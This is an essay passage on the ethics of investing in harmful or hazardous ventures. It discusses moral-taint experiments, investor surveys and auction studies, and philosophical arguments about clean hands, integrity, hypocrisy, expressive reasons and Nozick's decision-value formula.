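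Tasimi and Gelman later gave similar choices to children in two age groups. Both groups preferred an unstolen dollar from a bad person to a stolen dollar from a neutral person, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Simple contagion does not predict this preference, because the bad person had handled the unstolen dollar. The children apparently cared more about whether the dollar had been stolen than about the character of the person offering it. They also varied a good deal, which Tasimi has said intrigues him.

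The effect on adults may be fragile. Two later experiments adapted Tasimi and Gelman's design, one with a $1 note and the other with a $100 note. They changed the wording so that some participants read about themselves as the person acting and others as the person acted upon. Participants who read about themselves as the person acting wanted the money almost equally whatever its history.

Stolen money is also an imperfect test of taint, because it still belongs to the victim. A person who doesn't want it may be respecting the victim's property. The Wal-Mart prize is a better test, since nobody else had an obvious claim to the $50, and it is closer to a dividend from a company that behaves badly.

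### What ethical investors report

The best-known survey of investors' motives, by Alan Lewis and Craig Mackenzie, covered 1,146 British investors in ethical unit trusts, which are pooled funds open to the public. According to the UK Data Service, which holds the data, the researchers sent out a six-page questionnaire with the trusts' regular newsletters. Mildenberger reports that 84 per cent wanted to avoid harmful companies, 69 per cent wanted their investments to be ethically clean, and 73 per cent wanted to support companies with a positive impact on society.

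These motives overlap heavily. At least 57 per cent of the sample must have wanted both to avoid harmful companies and to support good ones, because the figures for the two motives, 84 and 73 per cent, add up to 157. A wish to avoid harmful companies is ambiguous, since an investor might avoid them to stay clean or because she expects to hurt them. The sample contains only people who had already bought an ethical fund, so we can't infer from it how common these motives are among investors in general.

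Someone who cared only about results should be willing to invest in a bad company if that were the best way to reform it. In *Support for investor activism among U.K. ethical investors* (2000), Lewis and Mackenzie report that most respondents favoured the usual practice of avoiding such companies, accompanied by lobbying and dialogue. Only minorities favoured investing in ethically failing companies to change them. This is consistent with a wish to avoid moral taint, although some respondents may have believed that avoidance works.

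But the companion paper, *Morals, money, ethical investing and economic psychology* (2000), by Lewis and Mackenzie, describes people who held ethical and "not so ethical" investments at the same time. That is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of contamination, which would usually lead people to avoid tainted investments altogether.

More recent surveys have similar limits. RNZ's *New Zealanders stand by ethical investment* (2025) reports that 75 per cent of New Zealanders wanted their retirement and managed funds invested ethically and responsibly. The team behind the survey thinks that more investors now want to have a positive impact as well as avoid harm.

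By contrast, the 509 professional managers of share portfolios surveyed in *Sustainable Investing in Practice* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2025) considered companies' environmental and social records mainly for financial reasons, even in sustainable funds. Constraints such as fund mandates and clients' wishes affected 72 per cent of them. Social and environmental impact mattered much less. Some of those constraints may well come from a client's wish for clean money, but a manager can sell the shares without feeling anything about them.

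### Paying for goodness that happens anyway

An experimenter can separate motives that a questionnaire runs together, by fixing exactly what a purchase will change. Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, did this with an auction. Each participant began with $2 in her own wallet and $1 in a wallet for a charity she had chosen, and then bid for shares in three invented companies:

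- A neutral company paid its whole profit to the shareholder.
- An ethical company gave between 10 and 50 cents of its profit to the charity and paid out the rest.
- An unethical company took between 10 and 50 cents from the charity and paid that to the shareholder on top of its profit.

After each bid, a computer drew a random price, and the participant bought the share at that price if her bid was higher. This procedure gives people no reason to bid anything other than what the share is worth to them. Participants first had to answer every question correctly in a quiz about where the money went, and 832 of 1,047 did.

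In one version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the other, it gained or lost only if she bought. Call the dividend *s* and the charity's gain *c*, which is negative when the company takes money. Let α be the value she puts on each dollar the charity receives when she owns the share, and β the value when she does not. Her best bid in the first version is

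$$b = s + (\alpha - \beta)c$$

and in the second it is

$$b = s + \alpha c$$

Someone who cares only about results values a dollar to the charity equally in both cases, so α equals β and she bids just *s* in the first version. If a company earns 90 cents, gives 40 to charity and pays out 50, she bids 50 cents, because the charity gets its 40 cents whatever she bids.

Participants bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar that went to charity, even when buying the share did not affect the donation. Their bids rose by only 61 cents for each extra dollar of their own dividend, apparently because they weren't paying full attention. After correcting for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that owning the share made each charity dollar worth 61 cents to the participant. This is strong evidence that many people care about what a company does partly because they own a share of it.

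Bonnefon and colleagues also conclude that there is no evidence that participants sought impact, which seems too strong. When the purchase did decide what the charity received, bids rose by 55 cents per dollar instead of 37. This gap is not statistically significant, since one that large would turn up about 13 per cent of the time if the true gap were zero. But the published standard errors are also compatible with a gap of around 40 cents. In a separate group of 245 participants, who played for stakes five times as high, bids rose by 56 cents instead of 30. Combining the two samples gives a gap of roughly 20 cents, which is on the edge of significance. The participants probably cared somewhat about impact, and more about ownership.

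The unethical companies are the closest thing in this literature to a hazardous venture. In the version where buying changed nothing, bids fell by 46 cents for each dollar a company took from charity and rose by 28 cents for each dollar it gave. The difference is suggestive (p = 0.08) and would fit an aversion to taint that is stronger than the attraction of virtue. But anyone who bought the unethical share also received the money taken from charity. The lower bids could be a reaction to that profit, which a share that has never paid a dividend, for example, does not provide.

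Most participants could also give to the charity directly at the end. Having this option did not significantly change how they bid, and about a quarter of them donated. Anyone who overpaid for an ethical share in the first version gave the extra money to the experimenters, when she could have given it to the charity. This was a mistake if she wanted to help the charity, but it makes more sense if she wanted to own something good.

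### Does more impact fetch a higher price?

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, varied how much good an investment did. They recruited experienced investors, with an average age of about 62, from a Dutch shareholders' association and analysed the choices of 196 of them. Each chose repeatedly between a conventional fund and a sustainable one as the fees changed. The researchers made real €1,000 investments for ten participants and paid for the corresponding emission cuts.

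Heeb and colleagues told one group of investors that a sustainable fund saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide and another group that it saved five tonnes. The first group would pay €42.49 extra for the fund and the second €48.78, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.363). Afterwards, 95 per cent could recall the exact saving, so they had not missed the figures. The method was also able to detect a difference. When 89 other investors chose between funds with different past returns, a tenfold increase in the advantage raised the price they would pay from €12.82 to €121.22.

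The result was the same among wealthy people recruited through impact-investing networks, which suggests that it isn't just due to ordinary investors being unused to thinking about impact. In slides for a January 2022 conference, Heeb and colleagues report that these wealthy investors would pay €48.38 for the small saving and €49.64 for the large one, with 59 people in each group. Investors who saw two sustainable funds side by side were slightly more sensitive to impact, and would pay 28 per cent more for ten times as much.

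Willingness to pay was correlated with how good people felt about choosing the sustainable fund, and that feeling did not depend on how much carbon the fund saved. Heeb and colleagues therefore describe the average investor of this kind as optimising a "warm glow". This is plausible, but insensitivity to scale does not show that people are indifferent to results. In a 1992 study cited in the slides, people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, though presumably they wanted the birds to live. People are bad at putting prices on unfamiliar quantities. In the auction, where the good was measured in dollars, bids rose almost in proportion to it.

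A newer study suggests another explanation, which is that investors do care about results but overestimate them. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, surveyed 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academic experts about a typical green fund. Among the investors, 76 per cent agreed that putting €10,000 into it for ten years would make a relevant contribution to cutting emissions, while 62 per cent of the experts disagreed. The median investor thought it would offset 10 per cent of one person's carbon footprint, whereas the experts' median was 2 per cent and their most common answer was zero. Investors ranked the fund above voting for a party that prioritises climate action, and experts ranked it last of six options.

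The researchers then showed some of the investors what the experts thought, and the average extra fee they would pay fell from 61 to 47 basis points. So beliefs about impact affect what people will pay, which is hard to explain if they want only to own something virtuous. But more than three quarters of the premium remained, and most investors still chose the green fund. Some of the remaining premium may come from investors who did not fully believe the experts.

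In their explanations, the investors mostly wrote about what the companies in the fund do, while the experts wrote about what the investment would change. Heeb and colleagues treat this as a difference in mental models of how investing works. For many investors it probably is, since they often assumed that their money supported the companies directly. But an investor who understood finance and cared about taint would also write about the companies.

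### The debunking argument

Evidence about what investors want does not show what they ought to do. The 84 per cent who wished to avoid harmful companies could all be wrong, and there could be a good reason to avoid such companies even if no investor had ever been moved by it. But psychology can be indirectly relevant to the moral question when someone offers a feeling as evidence for a moral claim.

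Suppose people recoil from tainted shares because of the same disgust response that makes them reject a drink a cockroach has touched. That response also reacts to harmless contact, so people would recoil whether or not they had a moral reason to refuse the share. Their recoil is then poor evidence that such a reason exists. There could still be one, but the defence of taint would lose a source of support it relies on heavily, because so much of it consists of cases that are supposed to feel wrong.

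The usual reply is that an emotion's origin does not determine whether it is fitting. Fear of a snake is fitting if the snake is dangerous, even if people inherited that fear from ancestors who lived among different snakes. Similarly, shame about an investment could be fitting even if it grew out of a mechanism for avoiding rotten meat.

This is correct, but it answers a stronger claim than the debunker needs. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will sometimes be right, but nobody learns the temperature from it. To use the feeling as evidence, a defender of taint has to show that it responds to morally relevant things and mostly doesn't arise without them.

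The reaction to the laundered shirt and the belief that Wal-Mart's $50 buys less both count against the defender, because they go beyond anything that could justify them. The rewording result is also awkward for the defender, because an aversion isn't a very stable guide to anything if a small change in how a sentence describes the participant can almost remove it.

Other findings favour the defender. The children distinguished a theft in the dollar's past from the bad character of the person offering it, which a crude fear of contact would not lead them to do. Bids in the auction changed roughly in line with the amount a company gave or took, whereas a brief touch from a cockroach is enough to spoil a drink. British ethical investors tolerated some dubious holdings. In these respects, people's attitude to shares looks more like an ordinary moral judgement, which allows for degrees, than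 like disgust.

The biggest gap in the debunker's argument is that none of these investor studies measured disgust. Heeb and colleagues asked about positive feelings, and Bonnefon and colleagues inferred motives from bids. It is therefore a conjecture that the disgust people feel about shirts extends to shares, which, unlike shirts, are electronic records that nobody has worn or touched.

An experiment could test the debunking argument fairly directly by offering investors shares in a blameless company once owned by a murderer. If they demanded a discount similar to the one they demand for shares in a company that harms people, the argument would be well supported. If they cared about the company's conduct and not about its previous owner, they would at least be responding to something morally relevant. My guess is that the second result is more likely, at least for small holdings.

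## Clean hands, integrity and the charge of self-indulgence

Taint depends on what somebody else has done. An investor may also refuse a share because of what she herself would be doing by buying it. People sometimes call this keeping their hands clean and sometimes call it acting with integrity, but the two are not always the same.

Suppose a laboratory offers two chemists work on nerve gas. One has campaigned against chemical weapons since she was a student, and the other has never thought about them. If developing nerve gas is wrong, both have a reason to decline in order to keep their hands clean, since that reason applies to anyone who might do the work. Only the campaigner also has a reason of integrity, because the work would go against a commitment that makes her who she is. A person can also have a reason of integrity when her hands would stay clean either way. A lifelong teetotaller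 who thinks other people may drink if they like would do no wrong by running a bar, but she might not be able to do it without giving up something central to her life.

### Not through me

Clean hands is an example of what philosophers call an agent-relative constraint. Such a constraint forbids each person to do a certain kind of thing herself, even if by doing it she could stop other people from doing more of it. A rule against murder, for example, makes each person responsible for her own conduct, so she may not kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five. If everyone instead shared the goal of minimizing the number of murders, she would sometimes have to commit the one murder.

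The best-known expression of this idea is in Solzhenitsyn's *Nobel Lecture* (1972), where he said that an ordinary brave man takes no part in lies. Lies may come into the world and even rule it, but "only not through me". He added that writers and artists can do more, because they can defeat the lie.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover named this the Solzhenitsyn principle in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). The paper discusses a common excuse, using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Most people would not take this excuse seriously from a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, although other people would take those jobs too. But Glover thinks the excuse is very hard to refute, especially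 for people who judge acts by their consequences.

Glover first deals with the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that an unnoticeable harm counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it adds up to, and calls this the principle of divisibility. By this principle, the endowment whose refusal would cost a company about $360 a year cannot treat that effect as zero, though it may still treat it as $360. The principle does not answer the scientist's excuse, because someone else will take his place if he refuses.

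Glover also thinks that asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a proper description of an act must include everything that affects its consequences. For the scientist, that includes the fact that an equally qualified person will take the job if he declines it, so the question about everyone gets the same answer as the question about him alone. Some versions of the test leave out what other people will do, but following them can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if all countries did. Irvine's reply to the small-purchase objection relies on the same question, so this is a serious problem for it.

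Fairness may give an investor a better argument. Glover thinks it is unfair not to help push a car up a hill, because the others are left with more work, but not unfair to skip voting in an election that your party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, replies that unfairness can be bad even when it burdens nobody. An investor who buys shares that boycotters have sold looks worse than the non-voter, because she gets a slightly higher return from their sacrifice and her purchase cancels some of the pressure they hoped to apply. But this argument applies only if there is a boycott that deserves her support.

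Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence his colleagues a little and can look for more useful research. But refusing doesn't always have better side effects. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. If he still refuses, he is relying on the Solzhenitsyn principle. Glover rejects this principle, partly because it assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing it.

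Most people believe there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Without one, letting a stranger starve would be as bad as poisoning him. But even if Glover is wrong to deny the difference, the investor has a problem that the scientist does not. She can object "not through me" only if the harm would happen through her. The venture endangers people, and she only owns part of it, so a constraint against endangering people applies to her only if owning a share counts as taking part. If Langtry is right about complicity, the investor has a clean-hands reason to refuse even one share, but on a purely causal view she has hardly any such reason.

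### People who may not keep their hands clean

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that the wish for clean hands is sometimes a failure of duty. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by making a corrupt deal with a local party boss over school construction contracts. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal if enough depends on the election, because standing for office committed him to trying to win. In a harsher example, a new leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings.

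Walzer thinks that both politicians may do what they ought to do and still be guilty of a wrong. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's welfare, will find this confused, since someone who acted rightly has nothing to be guilty about. Walzer replies that we want leaders who have scruples about such acts and can overcome them, and that a leader's willingness to bear the guilt is our only evidence that he is such a person.

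He does not extend this to private people, who probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He compares this right to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. A private investor can therefore stay out of a hazardous venture without failing anybody. A pension trustee is more like the candidate, because she has agreed to look after other people's interests, and that is true whether or not the fund itself can have a conscience.

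Walzer also separates the candidate's reasons from his feelings. The candidate's reluctance to bargain with the party boss deserves respect if he believes that his supporters trust him not to make such deals, or that the deal would corrupt his relations with other people. His reluctance is not very interesting if the thought of bargaining just makes him feel unclean. The same criticism applies to a trustee who refuses to meet the directors of a hazardous venture merely because she finds them repellent.

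None of this excuses simply holding the shares. Walzer's politicians dirty their hands to achieve something important that they could not achieve otherwise. A trustee who keeps her shares but never votes them or speaks to the company achieves nothing comparable.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the standard example of integrity in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

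George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he declines, the job will go to another young chemist who would pursue the research more zealously. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and the reasoning behind it is worse. People build their lives around commitments to other people, causes or careers. Even a utilitarian should want them to, since much of human happiness comes from caring about something other than happiness. But the utilitarian then treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, which he should give up whenever doing so makes the total higher. Here the total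 is higher largely because the man who would otherwise take the job is keen to develop weapons, so what George must do with his life depends on another man's enthusiasm. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates him from the convictions that his actions come from.

The argument does not imply that integrity overrides every other consideration. In Williams's companion example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he does not think the answer is obvious.

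He does not work out why the two cases differ, but part of the explanation is surely that Jim's refusal would have worse consequences. If Jim refuses, nineteen people who could have lived will die in front of him. If George refuses, his family will go on struggling, and some research may go faster, which may or may not hurt anyone. A commitment that can outweigh the consequences of George's refusal might easily fail to outweigh those of Jim's.

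### From the job to the index fund

People who refuse to invest often take George's case as a model, but an investor gives a company much less than an employee does. Suppose George has found work elsewhere and has $100,000 to invest. The laboratory is raising money, and if he declines, another investor will provide the same amount.

George no longer gives the laboratory his time or skill, and he doesn't have to try to make the research succeed. This removes most of what made the job an attack on his integrity, because he can spend his working life on things he believes in. The clean-hands reason is weakened less, because his money would pay for the equipment, and a constraint against helping to develop these weapons plausibly covers funding their development.

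Asking George to invest rather than take the job also removes most of the case for accepting. The rival chemist was more zealous than George and would have done more harm, but another investor's $100,000 would buy the same equipment as George's. George could probably earn a similar return elsewhere, so his family would lose little. Refusing to invest would therefore harm hardly anyone.

Now suppose George buys existing shares from another holder. The laboratory receives nothing, so he isn't paying for the research. The clean-hands reason then depends entirely on whether owning part of the laboratory makes him complicit.

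George's integrity is still at stake to some extent. If he has campaigned for years to have chemical weapons banned, a ban could now cost him much of his $100,000, which gives him a reason to hope that his own campaign fails. Someone who didn't care about the cause could hold the same investment without betraying anything. But having a financial interest that conflicts with his cause is much less serious than spending his life on work that does. He could own the shares and campaign as hard as before, like a football fan who bets against her own team so that a defeat will hurt less. Many fans would refuse to make that bet, and their reason looks like a small-scale form of integrity.

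Finally, suppose George puts the $100,000 into an index fund that holds the whole market, and the laboratory makes up one ten-thousandth of the fund. He now has $10 in the laboratory. He didn't choose it, he has no vote in it, and he may not know the fund owns it.

Langtry argues in *The Ethics of Shareholding* that holding shares through an intermediary usually makes no moral difference. He imagines an investor called Sarah who is considering buying shares in Grubstake, a company that owns shares in a persistent wrongdoer. One isolated bad holding would not threaten her moral standing. But if Grubstake chooses its investments on purely financial criteria, and can foresee that they will include a significant number of wrongdoers, its policy is wrong and it carries out that policy on behalf of each of its shareholders. Sarah should therefore not buy the shares. Langtry thinks it doesn't matter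 that Grubstake only foresees investing in wrongdoers and does not aim to do so.

His exception for people who would face a very great burden covers some pension savers. Some jobs, such as academic posts in Australia, require membership of a particular pension scheme, and people can permissibly join the scheme to keep the job. They may then have a duty to lobby its board to screen investments.

If Langtry is right about small direct shareholdings, it is hard to exempt index funds from his argument. Nearly every broad fund owns some companies that persistently do wrong, so the argument condemns most people who voluntarily save in one. That may be a reason to doubt his premise that every shareholder authorises the board, since a critic could reasonably be more confident that these savers are innocent than that the premise is true.

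Integrity gives George little reason to avoid the fund, because owning $10 of the laboratory does not require him to set aside anything he cares about. If a fund without weapons companies cost the same, he would naturally choose it, as a vegetarian might prefer a restaurant that uses a separate pan. If that fund charged half a percentage point more, he would pay $500 a year to avoid owning $10 of shares, and his campaign could make better use of the money.

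### Standing for something, and hypocrisy

Cheshire Calhoun argued in *Standing for Something* (1995) that integrity is a social virtue, and objected that philosophers had made it too private. On Williams's account, for example, George could have integrity alone on a desert island. People have to work out together what is worth doing, and each of them has only her own best judgement to contribute. A person of integrity stands by that judgement in front of others because she thinks it should matter to them. She lacks integrity if she hides her view, or abandons it under pressure or for a reward. Stubbornness is not enough, because she also has to take other people's objections seriously.

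Calhoun's account makes George's refusal of the job look less self-absorbed. People who are deciding whether to allow research on chemical weapons have some use for the opinion of a qualified chemist, particularly one who sticks to it against his own interests. The account also explains what is wrong with a campaigner secretly owning shares in the laboratory, even if the shares affect neither the laboratory nor her campaign. But it seems to support being open about an investment more than excluding it. George could keep his shares and still stand by his judgement if he said publicly that his pension fund owns a little of the laboratory and that he wants the government to close it.

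Campaigners who don't do this risk a charge of hypocrisy. Sugimoto mentions someone who preaches teetotalism but owns shares in a brewery. Sugimoto also mentions the British Medical Association, which drew criticism for opposing smoking while it held shares in companies with substantial tobacco interests. The business ethicist Richard DeGeorge concludes that anyone who thinks it unethical to make and sell cigarettes cannot consistently own stock in a company that does so.

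Joakim Sandberg, whose objections Sugimoto reports, replies that consistency never requires a particular change. The investor could also become consistent by keeping the shares and dropping the belief. The British Medical Association would have been consistent if it had decided that smoking was fine, but that would have been much worse than owning the shares.

Being serious about one's moral beliefs is not enough to make an investment decision right, even if a morally serious person would not give up a belief to keep an investment. Sandberg's example is Huckleberry Finn, whose conscience tells him that it is wrong to help a slave escape. Huck helps anyway, out of what he takes to be weakness, and does the right thing. Sandberg suggests that it has to matter whether the company really is doing wrong.

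This is a good objection to consistency as a reason for selling, but it misses much of what bothers people about hypocrisy. They may suspect that someone who warns about a product while holding shares in it doesn't believe her own warning. Her shares are weak evidence of this, since she can think the product both deadly and very profitable. They may also worry that she will soften her warnings when a new regulation threatens the share price, which is a reasonable worry even if she is sincere. Or they may resent her criticising other investors for doing what she does herself. Anyone who warns about AI while holding shares in AI companies invites the same complaints. None of them shows that a warning is false, and the doctors were right about smoking whatever shares they held.

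Campaigners have a practical reason to avoid looking like hypocrites, even if they aren't. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job for subtle utilitarian reasons, such as working slowly so that the research suffers, and who also campaigns against people who take such jobs. People who don't follow his reasoning would think him a hypocrite, which would make his campaign less effective. This is an ordinary difference-making reason, and for a prominent campaigner it may be a stronger reason to sell than clean hands or integrity.

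### The onion

Critics often say that people who act to keep their hands clean or preserve their integrity care more about their own purity than about anyone else's welfare. Glover illustrates the charge with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was to give an onion to a beggar, so her guardian angel holds out an onion to pull her to safety. When other sinners grab hold of it too, she kicks them away, saying that it is her onion and not theirs, and the onion breaks.

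Glover does not think everyone who refuses is like the woman who kicks the other sinners off the onion. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, he would be showing an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. He would be like her if he said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and now understood that he should keep his integrity even though nineteen more people would die.

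Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, replied that self-indulgence is a particular kind of motive, and that a person can act on moral grounds against the general welfare without having it. A man who gets himself killed doing his duty in a project that benefits nobody may be foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, partly because he loses his own life. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent if, for the sake of the greater good, he abandons somebody who depends on him but mainly cares about his image of himself as a benefactor.

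According to Williams, a person is self-indulgent when thoughts about his own virtue have displaced thoughts about what is needed, and he takes pleasure in having expressed that virtue. For example, he might act out of concern for his image as a great Tristan rather than out of great love for Isolde.

Williams rejects the charge that anyone who acts for the sake of integrity must be thinking about himself, because he holds that integrity is not a motive. A person shows integrity by acting on what he cares about most deeply, so if George refuses the job with integrity, he is thinking about the weapons and the people they would kill. "Not through me" is not a motive either, but it can express hatred of the act, pride or fear. Williams mentions that fear of pollution can attract a charge of cowardice.

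This reply is much less help to an investor who wants to avoid taint, because her motive is close to the one that Williams treats as suspect. The reply is also in tension with the "warm glow" that Heeb and colleagues found among investors in sustainable funds, since taking pleasure in one's own choice whatever it achieves is very close to Williams's description of self-indulgence. But a finding about the average investor doesn't show that any particular investor is self-indulgent, and Williams warns that it is hard to tell which motive someone has, even in one's own case.

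Glover and Williams also disagree about how readily a person should overrule his moral feelings. Glover gives the example of an atheist with a religious upbringing who feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning and is right to ignore the feeling. Similarly, someone revolted by animal experiments might consider their medical value and decide that his first reaction was excessive, without losing any integrity.

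Williams answers that a lapsed believer wants to be rid of his guilt entirely, whereas George endorses his hatred of chemical weapons, and even a utilitarian should be glad that he has it. If such a hatred is a settled part of someone's character, he cannot switch it off whenever a calculation requires. This is convincing about the job, where George would have to suppress the feeling every working day, but less convincing about shares. Williams accepts that some moral feelings, such as those about keeping promises, can adapt to utilitarian reasoning up to a point. An aversion to owning shares in certain companies is probably one of these, since George could own a little of the laboratory through a fund without hating its work any less.

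### Profits that could go to charity, and votes

Even where Williams's reply succeeds, it defends only the investor's motives. A refusal made from admirable motives can still leave other people worse off, so it matters whether hers does.

Refusing to fund a hazardous venture usually leaves nobody worse off. Suppose an investor sells $10,000 of shares in such a venture and buys other shares with the same expected return and similar risk. She can give away the profits from the new shares, though critics may say she should have kept the old ones and given away those profits instead. Her switch harms neither the people at risk nor any charity.

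The objection is stronger if the venture pays more than other investments. Suppose she has good reason to expect 10 per cent a year from it and only 8 per cent elsewhere, though investors rarely have good reason to expect this of a widely traded share. Over ten years, $10,000 would grow to about $25,900 in the venture and $21,600 elsewhere, so refusing costs about $4,300. She bears that cost if she would have spent the money on herself, and Williams treats this as some evidence against self-indulgence. But if she would have given the money to people in danger, the cost falls on them. The charge is therefore most serious against the most generous investors. That seems unfair to them, but it follows because other people were relying on their money or would have benefited from it.

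A generous investor can answer the charge of self-indulgence if owning the shares is itself wrong. Nobody may rob a shop to support a hospital, and an agent-relative constraint would rule out raising money through complicity in the same way. But this answer works only if the argument about complicity succeeds, and her discomfort can't support it. If she merely dislikes owning the shares, then $4,300 of medical care for strangers matters more than her peace of mind. Integrity is a stronger reason than discomfort but a weaker one than a constraint. It might justify the refusal of someone who has spent her life opposing this kind of venture, but few investors have done that.

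Votes matter less than profits for most investors, because a small shareholder almost never decides a vote, though a large one may. Suppose an investor owns 15 per cent of a hazardous venture, and a binding resolution to make it much safer will pass only with her support. If she sells to someone indifferent, the resolution will fail. She is more like Jim than George, because she can bring about a large benefit and the people in danger would presumably beg her to stay.

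Neither clean hands nor integrity gives her much reason to sell. Langtry's exception for large shareholders covers her, so on his view her hands are clean as long as she uses her votes. Walzer might say her hands are dirty and she should keep the shares anyway. If she has integrity in Williams's sense and cares about the people in danger, she will vote to protect them. Solzhenitsyn expected more of writers than of ordinary people because writers could do more, and the same seems true of large shareholders. If she sold knowing that the resolution would fail, and took comfort in no longer owning the shares, she would deserve the comparison with the old woman and her onion.

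But if the other shareholders outvote her year after year and she has no realistic plan for changing their minds, she no longer has a better excuse than a small investor for keeping her shares, and she is making far more money from the danger.

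## What owning or refusing a share expresses

A shareholder who loses every vote can still sell her shares and say why. Even if she knows that the sale will change nothing, she may have an expressive reason to sell, based on what the sale means rather than what it causes.

Such reasons are familiar outside finance. Suppose a guest at a large dinner stays seated while the others stand to toast a man who swindled her sister. The man doesn't notice, her sister isn't there, and the toast goes ahead. Most people would understand why she stayed seated, and would think it irrelevant that standing would have made no difference.

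Owning a share is less obviously like joining a toast. People stand for a toast to honour someone, and everybody in the room knows it, whereas people mostly buy shares to make money.

### Dissociating oneself from a wrong

Thomas Hill (1979), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, discusses people who denounce a serious injustice with no reasonable hope of ending it, preventing another or stirring anyone's conscience. Protesting may even be dangerous for them. Some onlookers admire them and say that nobody should stand silently by. Others think they are foolish and suspect that they only want to feel or appear pure. Hill finds the critics easy to understand, because they judge acts by their probable consequences, but he finds it harder to say what the admirers have in mind.

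Hill argues that a protester who cannot stop a wrong can still dissociate herself from it by refusing to go along with it. He thinks this is commendable because of the values she expresses, not the results she intends.

Dissociation makes most sense for someone whom others might otherwise count among the wrongdoer's supporters. A shareholder is in that position if people assume shareholders support the company, but someone who has never dealt with the company is not. A shareholder could dissociate herself by selling, but she could also keep the shares and condemn the business in public, as George could with the laboratory. Her statement would make her view much clearer than an unexplained sale, although people might wonder why she still takes the dividends.

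### How an act can express an attitude

Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, gives expression a much larger role. According to *An Expressive Theory of Contract*, she holds that there are many kinds of value with no common measure, and that a choice is rational when it adequately expresses those values. Economists usually call a choice rational if it best satisfies the chooser's preferences.

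Anderson and Pildes explain in *Expressive Theories of Law* that an act expresses a state of mind by manifesting it, so that people who interpret the act in context can recognise it. The state of mind need not cause the act, since musicians can play sad music without being sad. The person also need not want anyone to notice it. A shoplifter's furtive glances, for example, express her intention to steal even though she wants to hide it.

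Anderson and Pildes's main example concerns reasons for not visiting one's mother in hospital. Someone who stays away because he is contagious does nothing wrong, but someone who does the same thing to spare himself unpleasantness is callous. Yet avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason for not watching television. To judge an act, they therefore ask whether a person with the right attitudes to other people would accept its goal as a reason for doing it.

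Two people might each own 1,000 shares in a chemical company that endangers the town around its plant. One keeps her shares so she can propose safety resolutions at the annual meeting. The other keeps his because skimping on safety lets the company pay a higher dividend. Someone who cared properly about the town could keep the shares for her reason but not for his.

Anderson's theory therefore doesn't imply that every investor should sell. It also counts against some sales, such as when a large shareholder gives up a decisive vote on safety for his own comfort.

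Unlike those two, most shareholders own shares in the company because a fund manager bought them, and they have never thought about the town. It would be odd to say they express contempt for its residents, although their thoughtlessness becomes harder to excuse once somebody has told them about the danger.

### Nozick's formula

In his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Robert Nozick tried to fit symbols into decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Decision theorists already accept that an act gets value from its likely effects, as buying a lottery ticket does from the chance of a prize. Nozick argued that an act can also take on some of the value of what it symbolizes. Someone who treats others with respect, for example, symbolically puts herself on the side of what is valuable, and this becomes part of her reason for treating them that way.

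He proposed that a rational person chooses the act *A* with the highest "decision-value":

$$DV(A) = W_c \times CEU(A) + W_e \times EEU(A) + W_s \times SU(A)$$

CEU is the causally expected utility of the act, the value of what it is likely to bring about. EEU, the evidentially expected utility, also counts the value of things the act is only a sign of. Nozick mentions the Calvinists, whose conduct was supposed to reveal whether God had saved them but could not affect it. SU is the symbolic utility, the value of what the act stands for. Each W is the weight the person gives to that kind of value.

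Take an investor who is deciding whether to sell $10,000 of shares in a hazardous venture. For simplicity, measure everything by what it is worth to her in dollars, and compare selling with keeping:

- Selling costs her $50 in fees and has no noticeable effect on the company, so its causal value is −$50.
- Her choice is weak evidence of what like-minded investors will do. A mass sale would be worth $2,000 to her, and she thinks it has a 12 per cent chance if she sells and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. The evidential value of selling is 2 per cent of $2,000, or $40. (As Nozick suggests, this leaves out anything that her own sale causes, to avoid counting it twice.)
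- Selling symbolises siding with the people in danger, which she values at $200.

If her weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, selling beats keeping by

$$0.6 \times (-50) + 0.1 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 200 = 34$$

so she should sell. If she gave causal value a weight of 0.8 and symbolic value only 0.1, the total would be −16 and she should keep the shares. And if the venture paid so well that selling cost her $4,300 instead of $50, then even with the original weights she should keep them, unless the symbol were worth about $8,600 to her.

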